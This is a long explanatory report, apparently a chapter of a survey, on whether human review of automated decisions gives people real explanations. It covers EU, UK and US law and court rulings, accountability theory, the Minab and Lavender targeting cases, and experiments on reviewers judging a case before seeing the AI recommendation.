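SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned her down, a woman known in court as OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score to OQ either, because it did not have the formula.

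In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A credit agency in this position must qualify for one of Article 22's exceptions and give the person information about the logic behind the score.

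The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer at the end of the process, but its reach is uncertain. The CJEU was worried about a case with three parties, where the lender could not explain the score because it lacked the information. A benefits office that built its own model cannot claim to lack that information, but one that buys a secret model from a vendor is in a position much closer to that of OQ's lender.

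It is also unclear how a court would measure strong reliance within one office. If a reviewer agrees with 97 of 100 flags, she may be following the score, or the score may be good and she may have reached the same conclusions from the files. The office could distinguish these cases by showing reviewers the same file with different scores.

The initial selection might be an automated decision too. The Dutch tax authorities suspended childcare benefits as soon as their model selected an application, before anybody had reviewed it. The reasoning in SCHUFA strongly supports treating that selection as an automated decision with serious effects. But if a flag only leads somebody to open a file, a court might find the effect too small for Article 22 to apply. The claimant whose payslips turned out to be in order might then have no right to learn why the office opened the file.

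### Dun & Bradstreet and "meaningful information"

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked about the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

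An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already complied. When CK went to court again, a court-appointed expert drew up a much longer list of what she needed. It included the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

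The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognises "a genuine right to an explanation", though not in the form the expert wanted. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. If it believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

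The ruling entitles CK to an account of her own result. It settled an old argument over Article 15, which some scholars had read as requiring only a general description of the system that an organisation could write before deciding anyone's case.

The words "actually applied" also require a faithful explanation. A reviewer's sensible guess about the house move would not be enough, nor would a language model's explanation that nobody had tested against the behaviour of the system being explained.

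However, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits claim has two such counterfactual explanations, one about the house move and one about the revised income, and either alone could mislead the claimant. A court that wants the "procedure and principles" should ask for both.

### Uber's risk team

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride company. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to consider other facts.

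According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that the work of its review team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". In three of the cases, the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the driver. They ruled that Uber had made these decisions solely by automated means and had wrongly refused to explain the logic behind them.

Uber held a personal interview with the fourth driver before closing the account. The judges therefore thought it plausible that a person had really intervened, and this driver lost on both points. The interview may have been fair, and Uber told this driver, unlike the others, what behaviour led to the closure. But an employee can question a driver about suspicious trips without knowing why the software flagged them, so this driver may have lost the right to an explanation without having received one.

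The other cases covered systems for matching drivers with passengers, setting fares and scoring drivers for fraud. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three rulings, Metikoš (2023) reports that the court required the companies to disclose the factors they considered and the general weight of each. The court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything.

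Metikoš criticises the court for applying the right only to solely automated decisions. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. The words "at least in those cases" leave room for this wider reading, which also makes more sense for people whose cases depend on a score that somebody then approves. The CJEU's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet did not settle the question, because it concerned automated decisions under Article 22.

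Uber was slow to comply, and a court imposed a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that this case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The authority found that, without any human intervention, Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal and that the company says its policies include human reviews.

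The fine shows that having no reviewer can be expensive, but it doesn't settle what standard a reviewer must meet. The Dutch authority has been addressing that separately. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, its draft guidance from March 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when necessary. In April 2026 it began consulting on a draft about the right to an explanation.

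### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight and explanation in separate articles. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and watch for automation bias. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits, scoring people for credit and making several kinds of immigration decision.

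"Interpret" in Article 14 could mean two things. A reviewer might interpret a score of 0.90 correctly if she knows that nine out of ten claims with that score turned out to be irregular. Or she might need to know what raised this particular claim's score to 0.90. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, which suggests that lawmakers meant more than the first, but it does not guarantee her the reason for every output. It also gives the claimant no right to request anything.

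Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that seriously affect them, if an organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers most kinds of high-risk system. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Commission's original proposal had no such right, as Metikoš complained in 2023, and lawmakers added it later.

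The article does not contain the word "solely", so involving a human reviewer does not remove the right. This closes much of the gap in the GDPR, but the explanation may be less detailed. The benefits office could reply that the system flagged the claim and that an employee then read the file and stopped the payment because two months of earnings were missing. This arguably covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not explain why the system flagged the claim. A court might demand more, since saying only that the system flagged the claim is not a very meaningful explanation of its role.

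The Act exempts some tools from the high-risk category if they only prepare work for a person. An organisation might also try to claim this exemption, but a system on the high-risk list does not qualify if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, as the benefits score does.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements including Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for benefits, credit or immigration.

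Article 86 is in a different chapter, which does not appear among the postponed parts, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them have been postponed. An office could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, and that claimants therefore cannot invoke Article 86 until then. It is unclear which reading is better, and offices that want to avoid a dispute would be wise to answer requests now.

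None of this applies to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which Article 2 of the Act excludes. An EU member state's army using a system like Lavender would have no duty under the Act to explain the system's ratings. It would instead have to follow the law of war, which mainly concerns the evidence for a target.

### Britain's new rules

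Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means in most circumstances, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

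A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The test is better than asking whether a person was involved at all, but it still concerns what the reviewer did rather than what she understood. The dispute about the Home Office's IPIC tool could depend on this test, because Privacy International argues that officials' involvement is sometimes too slight to count. British judges can consider the CJEU's SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but need not follow them.

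*Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, guidance that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2020, recommends explaining AI-assisted decisions even when a person has the final say. It distinguishes explaining the rationale for a decision from explaining other things, such as who is responsible and what data the system used. An office that followed this advice would tell the claimant much more than Articles 22A to 22D require, but the guidance isn't binding and was written for the older law.

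Public bodies are also subject to ordinary administrative law, which imposes no general duty to give reasons, as the UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) notes in *AI and Public Law*. But legislation can impose one, and judges may require reasons where fairness demands it or where a decision resembles a court's. In Doody, a case about how long prisoners had to serve, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working". Sales adds that judges have been reluctant to accept reasons that an authority constructs after the decision.

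This helps a claimant whose reviewer simply followed the score, because the reviewer, if honest, would have to say that she had not thought about the case. It helps less if the reviewer did think about it, because her own reasons can satisfy the court while the score stays unexplained. Finding out about the score could be difficult because courts reviewing official decisions do not normally order disclosure or hear witnesses. Sales thinks they may have to become more willing to examine code and question experts.

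### California's automated decision rules

California has made the link between review and explanation unusually explicit. Its privacy agency's regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. Those rules cover important decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. People can ask how the technology processed their information to produce an output about them, but businesses can withhold trade secrets.

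These rules apply only if the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Cigna's medical directors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, would have struggled to meet a test like this.

A reviewer who meets this standard may learn something useful about the system, because she has to know how to interpret its output. But she doesn't have to share what she learns, because her involvement takes the decision outside these rules. The regulations apply to businesses and not to government agencies, so a Californian benefits office would have no duties under them.

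### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a credit application to give the main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, a lender that uses both a score and a human reviewer must explain whichever step caused the refusal. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes that stage and an employee then refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. The lender must therefore still explain a failed score even if an employee signs the refusal letter.

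The reasons must also be the actual ones, even if the applicant cannot see their relevance. If a lender's model counts the age of an applicant's car against him, the lender has to say so. This rule requires more faithfulness than most of those above, but little detail. The lender need not explain how or why the car's age mattered, and it has some choice over how to rank its reasons, as the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov showed.

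The Fair Credit Reporting Act deals with the problem that OQ faced in Germany. If a lender turns someone down partly because of a credit score from an agency, it must generally disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Neither law requires a human reviewer. An applicant can therefore get a fairly good explanation even if nobody looked at his application, although he may have no one to dispute it with.

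### A judge's discretion in State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took nearly the opposite approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that the secret formula behind his COMPAS scores violated his right to due process because he could not check their accuracy. The court rejected his argument, reasoning that he could see and correct the answers and public records used in the assessment, and that the sentencing judge was free to disagree with the result.

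But the court ruled that a judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about unfair results for minorities.

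These precautions are sensible, but they rely on the judge's discretion instead of knowledge of how the score was calculated. The warning doesn't specify what the judge should be careful about. Even if all of Loomis's answers were correct, the formula might have given one of them far too much weight, and neither he nor the judge could have discovered this.

The trial judge later said that he had used the assessment to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, but Green and Chen's experiments suggest that the score could still have influenced him. A higher court could review his reasons but could not establish from them what the score had contributed.

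SCHUFA's score was also a commercial secret, and a lender was formally free to ignore it. The European judges looked at what usually happened after a low score and concluded that the score had in effect determined the lender's decision. The Wisconsin judges relied more on what the sentencing judge was allowed to do and on the reasons he gave. The European approach is much more useful to somebody who wants to know where the score came from.

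### Which "why" each rule demands

| Rule | What the person affected can learn | Effect of genuine human review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The reason for the output | Removes the right, on the narrow reading |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing directly | Oversight is the duty itself |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The grounds and the system's role; perhaps the reason for the output | Leaves the right in place |
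| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | That an automated decision was made, with some information about it | Removes the safeguards |
| UK administrative law | The grounds, where there is a duty to give reasons | Makes the reviewer's reasons the ones that count |
| California's regulations | The reason for the output | Removes the right |
| US Regulation B | The reason for the output if the score caused the refusal, otherwise the grounds | Decides which of the two applies |
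| *State v. Loomis* | The grounds for the sentence | Makes a secret score acceptable |

Data protection law requires the office to tell the claimant its purpose, such as detecting fraud, and an explanation of the procedure might have to mention the threshold of 0.80. But none of these laws clearly gives him the right to learn why the office chose that threshold.

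## How does accountability for a decision differ from an explanation of it?

Organisations often say human review keeps them accountable for what an opaque system does. They can be right even if nobody can explain the system, because accountability depends on who has to answer for a decision and what can happen to them if they answer badly.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct. The forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. A forum could be a manager, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist, and the consequences could be a fine, a resignation or bad publicity. The consequences only have to be possible, so a minister whom parliament questions and then clears has still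 given an account.

The benefits reviewer fits this definition if she has to defend her decision before a tribunal that can overturn it. But she answers for what she did, which was to read the file and stop the payment. The tribunal can question her because the office named her as the person responsible, but she can't explain the score.

An explanation can also exist without accountability. If the office published its model online, an expert could work out why the claim scored 0.90, but nobody would have to justify using the model. Bovens therefore treats transparency as an aid to a forum's work, not as accountability in itself.

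People also use "accountability" more loosely, for a quality they praise in officials. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and separates it from accountability as a mechanism. An agency that calls its process accountable because a person signs every decision may be claiming the virtue without having the mechanism. It should be able to say whom that person answers to and what that overseer can do about a bad decision.

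### The Dutch cabinet's resignation

The Dutch parliament held ministers to account for the childcare benefits scandal while parents still had no explanation of their risk scores. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials in public in November 2020. Its December report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee also blamed parliament and the administrative courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

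The case met every part of Bovens's definition of accountability. But the committee dealt mainly with the harsh recovery of benefits and the failure to act on warnings, and it could condemn both without finding out how the model had scored anyone. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the model used nationality, but a parent who read this still could not tell whether nationality had raised her own score, or by how much. Amnesty's fuller account of the model came out nine months after the resignation.

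In what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the person at the top takes the blame for everyone below. This is quick, and it stops ministers from hiding behind their staff, but a minister may know nothing about why somebody put "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" into a model. Rutte's penalty was also fairly light. He stayed on as caretaker prime minister and formed a new government with the same four parties in January 2022.

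### Minab: reported causes and no official account

After the Minab school strike, the public learned much more about the causes than about who would be held accountable for them. Reporters traced much of the error to an outdated label in a target database. In March, a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). A general from outside Central Command investigated. Egypt Independent reported in August that, according to lawmakers, he submitted a first version of his report in April and Central Command has kept it since.

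One reason for the delay may be the number of people involved. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, a US official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes renewed demands from Congress in July. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor reported on the war.

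Congress is a forum in Bovens's sense, and some senators have tried to impose a consequence for the Pentagon's silence. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings. UN fact-finders have accused the United States of war crimes in Iran, but they can't make American officials answer questions. Anonymous officials have told reporters a good deal, but they choose what to reveal, and nobody can make them explain what they leave out.

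Several people have said that a human was responsible, without saying who. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that whether or not the military had used his company's model in the strike, "a human made that final call, not Claude". The sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) also blame people. These claims may well be right, but a committee cannot question an unnamed person, so for now they only move the blame away from the software.

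### Liability without an explanation

A court can hold someone responsible for a machine's result without finding out how the machine reached it. Under strict liability, a person has to pay for the harm she causes even if she was careful. In many places, a company that demolishes a building with explosives must pay for the neighbours' broken windows. The neighbours have to show that the blast broke the glass, but they don't have to show what went wrong with the charge.

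A legislature could treat flags in the same way and make the benefits office compensate everyone whose payment it wrongly stopped. If the office made 200 such mistakes a year and owed £500 for each, it would have a reason to spend up to £100,000 a year on preventing them, whatever their cause. Claimants would get compensation without an argument about Shapley values, but they would not find out why they had been flagged.

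The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software. A court may presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. But the directive provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a benefit that an office wrongly stopped.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that the proposal left out systems in which a person played a role, which gave organisations an incentive to say that a person was involved in theirs. The drafters had assumed that if a person acts on a system's advice, the victim can trace the harm to that person. That is usually true, but knowing who acted on the advice doesn't help the victim find out why it was wrong.

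States are responsible for what their armed forces do, so an international court could hold the United States responsible for Minab without dividing the blame between an analyst, a commander and Maven. But it would have to find that the United States had broken international law. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that this leaves a loophole for accidents, because a state that has done nothing wrongful owes nothing under these rules. She wants a separate way to compensate civilians, which would also give armed forces a reason to take more care.

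People harmed by a decision can receive an explanation of it without anyone being held legally responsible. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane, killing 290 people. The Navy investigated the crew's mistakes in detail and published much of what it found. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, and there was no legal finding of responsibility.

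### Can anyone be responsible for a machine's mistake?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. We normally blame people for things they could foresee and control. A learning machine may behave in ways that neither its developers nor its users could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame any of them, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. Adding a human reviewer may not close the gap. Although she approved the decision, it may be unfair to blame her too if she had no way to tell that the recommendation was wrong.

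Opacity can also prevent investigators from finding out where an error began. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, worries in *U.S. Military Is Using AI to Help Plan Iran Air Attacks* that relying on AI could be a way for militaries to avoid accountability for mistakes. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she describes targeting systems as several algorithms chained together, each passing its flaws on to the next. If a chain has five steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 77 per cent of the time. An officer who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell which step failed.

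An article in Responsible Statecraft argues that commanders, lawyers and courts cannot know the basis for any decision that an opaque AI system produces. That claim is too broad, since reporters learned a lot about Minab from old records and satellite pictures. But it could be true of a man whom Lavender rated 90, if nobody kept the version of the model that rated him.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, often without anyone committing a crime, so he thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen this accountability gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, answers that we should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can neatly compare humans with autonomous weapons, because armed forces mostly use AI together with people, and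 a series of linked errors by both may lead to one wrong target. Minab supports her doubt, because an old label, unconnected databases and some officers' trust in Maven may all have contributed, and it would be arbitrary to call the result either a human error or a machine error.

The people who chose to deploy a system can arguably answer for that choice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse. The writer Khachatryan holds that commanders, engineers and political authorities remain responsible because an algorithm cannot be tried in court.

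Crootof gives the example of the Pentagon hiring about 166 people under President Biden to help reduce civilian harm, then eliminating their positions under Hegseth. Whoever decided to eliminate the positions could explain that decision to Congress without knowing anything about how Maven selects a target.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo warns that a system's opacity could make it much harder to hold anyone to account. But she adds that planners can choose which data the system uses and have it flag old records. If they let it rely on outdated data, she argues, they violate the duty to take precautions, whatever the software does next. Gross failures to verify a target can also be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires.

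Bovens describes several ways a forum, such as a court or parliament, can deal with the problem of many hands, where so many people shape a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A court can hold the whole organisation liable, or parliament can hold the minister responsible. In a small body such as a cabinet, all the members can share the blame. The forum has to trace each person's contribution only if it wants to judge people by what they individually contributed. Opacity is therefore a strong argument against blaming individuals, especially against punishing them criminally, but a much weaker argument against making a government or an insurer answer for what it did.

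The reply works best when the people in charge took an obvious risk. Suppose a military tested a system for a year, used current data, gave analysts plenty of time and still bombed a family by mistake. Its commanders could defend their decision to use the system, and it would be unfair to punish them. The family's relatives would have a sound account of why the military trusted the software, but they still might not learn why the software selected that house.

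### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases where the operator closest to a machine takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but an indicator in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the indicator showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them. They did make a serious mistake, but so did whoever designed the indicator.

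Fault is harder to assign in the case of the Vincennes, which shot down a passenger plane. Crootof says that the ship's combat system had labelled the plane as a fighter, and that the crew trusted the label despite contradictory data. The Navy's investigators concluded that the system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data under stress. The mistake was partly human in both accounts, but a navy that has bought an expensive system has an interest in finding its sailors at fault.

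An organization can deliberately use human review to put someone in this position. An article in Small Wars Journal objects to placing the whole legal burden on a final operator who lacks the time or information to contest a confident recommendation. The benefits office's reviewer is in much the same position if the office tells her to clear 200 flags a day and then disciplines her for a wrong one. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. The office can say the reviewer had the final say, although its managers chose the model, the threshold and the workload.

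This does not excuse every reviewer. Cigna's medical directors worked within a process the company designed, but a doctor who signs a denial on medical grounds knows whether she has opened the file. A forum should ask what the reviewer could see, how long she had and what would have happened if she had refused. If B. had insisted on reading the intelligence behind each name, his superiors might have replaced him with an officer who did not. In that case his superiors would be answerable too, though this would not justify his approvals.

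### Justifying a system instead of explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that we should worry less about explaining opaque systems and more about whether we can justify using them. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move somebody to act whether or not they are good reasons, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. They think a good explanation needs motivating reasons, which post-hoc software can't provide, while a justification needs only normative ones.

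One of their examples is a system that decides who receives scarce donated organs. They say the most important question is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable. On one promising account, a model is justifiable if there is an adequate ethical case for how its expected benefits and harms are distributed among people. If it is also reliable, people can trust it without understanding it, as they trust paracetamol.

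They also compare justification to an appeal. An American appeals court accepts the trial court's factual findings and checks whether the judge's stated reasons are sound and whether she made legal errors. It does not try to discover what really motivated her.

Babic and Cohen's argument is persuasive about the reason for the rule. A benefits office should have to show that its system catches enough fraud to justify the harm to honest claimants, and a perfect explanation of every score would not show that. Their argument is close to Hadfield's view that any legitimate reason is enough, which they had earlier rejected. But they do not present the justification as an explanation of what the model did.

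Their own example of an unfair system shows that justification can miss a bad reason. They imagine a transparent method of allocating organs that works well, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding a system can reduce trust in it, but people lose trust here because they have discovered a bad reason. If the same rule were hidden in an opaque model, the overall distribution might look acceptable, since few patients drive red sports cars. An auditor would find the problem only if she thought to compare those patients with everyone else.

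The comparison with appeals has a similar weakness. A trial judge writes down her own reasons, which can be publicly shown to be wrong. A model's output of 0.90 comes with no reasons, so someone else has to justify the decision afterwards. The office might say that its system finds fraud efficiently, but, as with Lavender's 90 per cent accuracy, that answer would be the same for everyone the system flagged.

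### Secrecy added to opacity

Forums have even more trouble when the organisation is secret as well. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this a "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name. The outer box is the secrecy of national security agencies, which keep most of their work from the public, and the inner box is any AI they use that their own officials don't fully understand. A congressional committee with security clearance can read the target file, but may find that the officials who wrote it can't explain the recommendation either.

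Secrecy about a system needs a different remedy from a model that nobody can explain, and an organisation can benefit from confusing the two problems. If a minister says that nobody can explain the model, parliament may stop asking for information that the government could disclose, such as the threshold for flagging someone, the test results and the number of people wrongly flagged.

Cofone and Strandburg explain this temptation as a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on another person, the agent, to act for her. The agent may have different interests and usually knows more about what he is doing. Here the principal is the public, and the agents are the agencies and companies that build and use decision systems. They often say that secrecy stops people from gaming the system or protects valuable inventions. That may be true, but they also decide what to keep secret, so they can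 hide a cheap or biased model that might embarrass them.

Cofone and Strandburg begin with evidence that reveals little about how a model works. Suppose a benefits office wrongly flags 3,000 honest claimants a year and misses 50 fraudulent ones. The office loses money when it misses fraud, but much of the harm from false flags falls on the honest claimants. This imbalance might have a good explanation, since the office may clear most flags within a day. Under their proposal, the office would have to provide that explanation or disclose more about the system. The disclosure could vary by audience, so an auditor might see details that a competitor would not.

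This approach fits Bovens's definition well, because the auditor can question and judge the office without understanding the model. But it depends on somebody counting the errors. A benefits office can't know how many frauds it missed unless it investigates some unflagged claims, and the Pentagon says it doesn't know which strikes used AI.

### Punishment without learning

According to Bovens, accountability has three main purposes: to let citizens control their government, to discourage abuse of power and to help organisations learn. A resignation or a fine can serve the first two even if the cause of the harm remains unknown, but learning usually requires finding out what went wrong.

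Suppose the benefits model mistakes corrected postcodes for house moves, which produces 60 false flags a year. A careless reviewer stops payments in 30 of these cases. The office dismisses her, and her replacement wrongly stops payments in only 10. The office still opens 60 needless investigations. If someone had found the postcode error, the office would have avoided both the stopped payments and the investigations. The other reviewers, who know only that a colleague lost her job over stopped payments, might also start clearing fraudulent claims.

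The threat of punishment can make the cause harder to find. International rules on aviation accidents separate safety investigations from the search for blame, partly because pilots and engineers speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be used to convict them. In the Minab inquiry, according to the CNN report, the Pentagon's investigation replaced a further assessment that would normally have followed, because the two could not take place at the same time.

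Public account-giving can also matter to bereaved families. Bovens notes that it lets victims voice their grievances and can help bring a tragic period to an end. Amnesty International USA asks the American authorities both why the Minab strike happened and who was responsible, but a court martial might establish only who was responsible. If the Pentagon punishes the officer who approved the target but does not connect the analyst's tool to the target database, the next note about a converted building could go missing in the same way.

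## What would make human review produce real reasons?

To find out whether a mistake came from the model, the data or the reviewer, an office has to know what the reviewer thought, what she read and what the system did. Researchers and regulators have proposed several changes to human review, some to help the reviewer give better grounds for her decision and others to help an investigator find the reason for the system's output. The evidence is stronger for some of these changes than for others.

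### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

The benefits reviewer could read the file and write down her own view before seeing the score of 0.90. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order on trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read about classroom problems, then chose a teaching plan and a reason for it from lists. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then change their answers. Another group saw the recommendation first. Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading. One treated a quiet student as uninterested, although the student took notes and finished the work.

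When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first got both the plan and the reason right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the advice first. They chose the right reason 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 40.6 per cent. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well, though the study was too small to rule out a modest loss from judging first. An answer counted as right if a panel of experts preferred it, and trainees did not have to write their own reasons.

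*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a weaker benefit. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. In one of the three cases, a supposed AI system contradicted the statements. Among people who judged that case before seeing the system's assessment, 66.2 per cent got it right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2 per cent gave the right answer, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people accepted the wrong assessment outright, but nearly half settled on a "medium" probability of guilt.

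The tasks and participants were so different that it is hard to tell why the benefit lasted in one study and faded in the other. But a written first judgement is useful even if the reviewer later abandons it. Suppose she writes "clear this claim, the new job explains the income", sees the score and opens an investigation. Anyone who reads the file can see that the score probably changed her mind, without relying on her memory.

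Software can enforce this order fairly easily. In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) describe a document-assessment tool that requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before seeing the AI's, then displays the two side by side. They did not test whether this improved the reviewers' decisions.

If a system flags claims for review and the reviewer sees only those claims, she knows that each one was flagged even if the office hides the score. She can judge independently only if the office mixes in some claims that the system did not flag.

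### Evidence with a source and a date

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends showing reviewers the exact passages behind a claim, the date of each passage, and any sources that conflict, with evidence kept separate from inference. The paper is an opinion piece based on other people's research, but the outdated label on the Minab school supports its advice. A benefits reviewer who sees "new address, from a form received on 3 March" instead of "recent move" knows which form to check.

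Evidence helps only if the reviewer looks at it. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. These rates won't carry over to a benefits office, because people get tired and skip lines, but people also miss errors in documents they never open.

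Showing sources mainly improves the grounds for a decision. It reveals the reason for the output only if the system used the sources it displays. A language model can cite a payslip that had no effect on its recommendation.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

The Home Office asks officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. An office could use the same form for both, on which the reviewer would name the document she relied on, the fact she found in it and the rule that makes that fact relevant. Accepting a recommendation would then take about as much work as rejecting it, so a tired reviewer would have less reason to accept. Kasneci and Kasneci add that she should write the justification in her own words.

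The evidence for this change is thin. Even official advice tends to focus on cases where reviewers disagree with the system. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should audit their decision logs in general, but record and analyse every override. Reviewers may also start pasting in a stock sentence. An auditor could spot that quickly, and would learn a good deal about the review from finding the same reason in 95 of 100 files.

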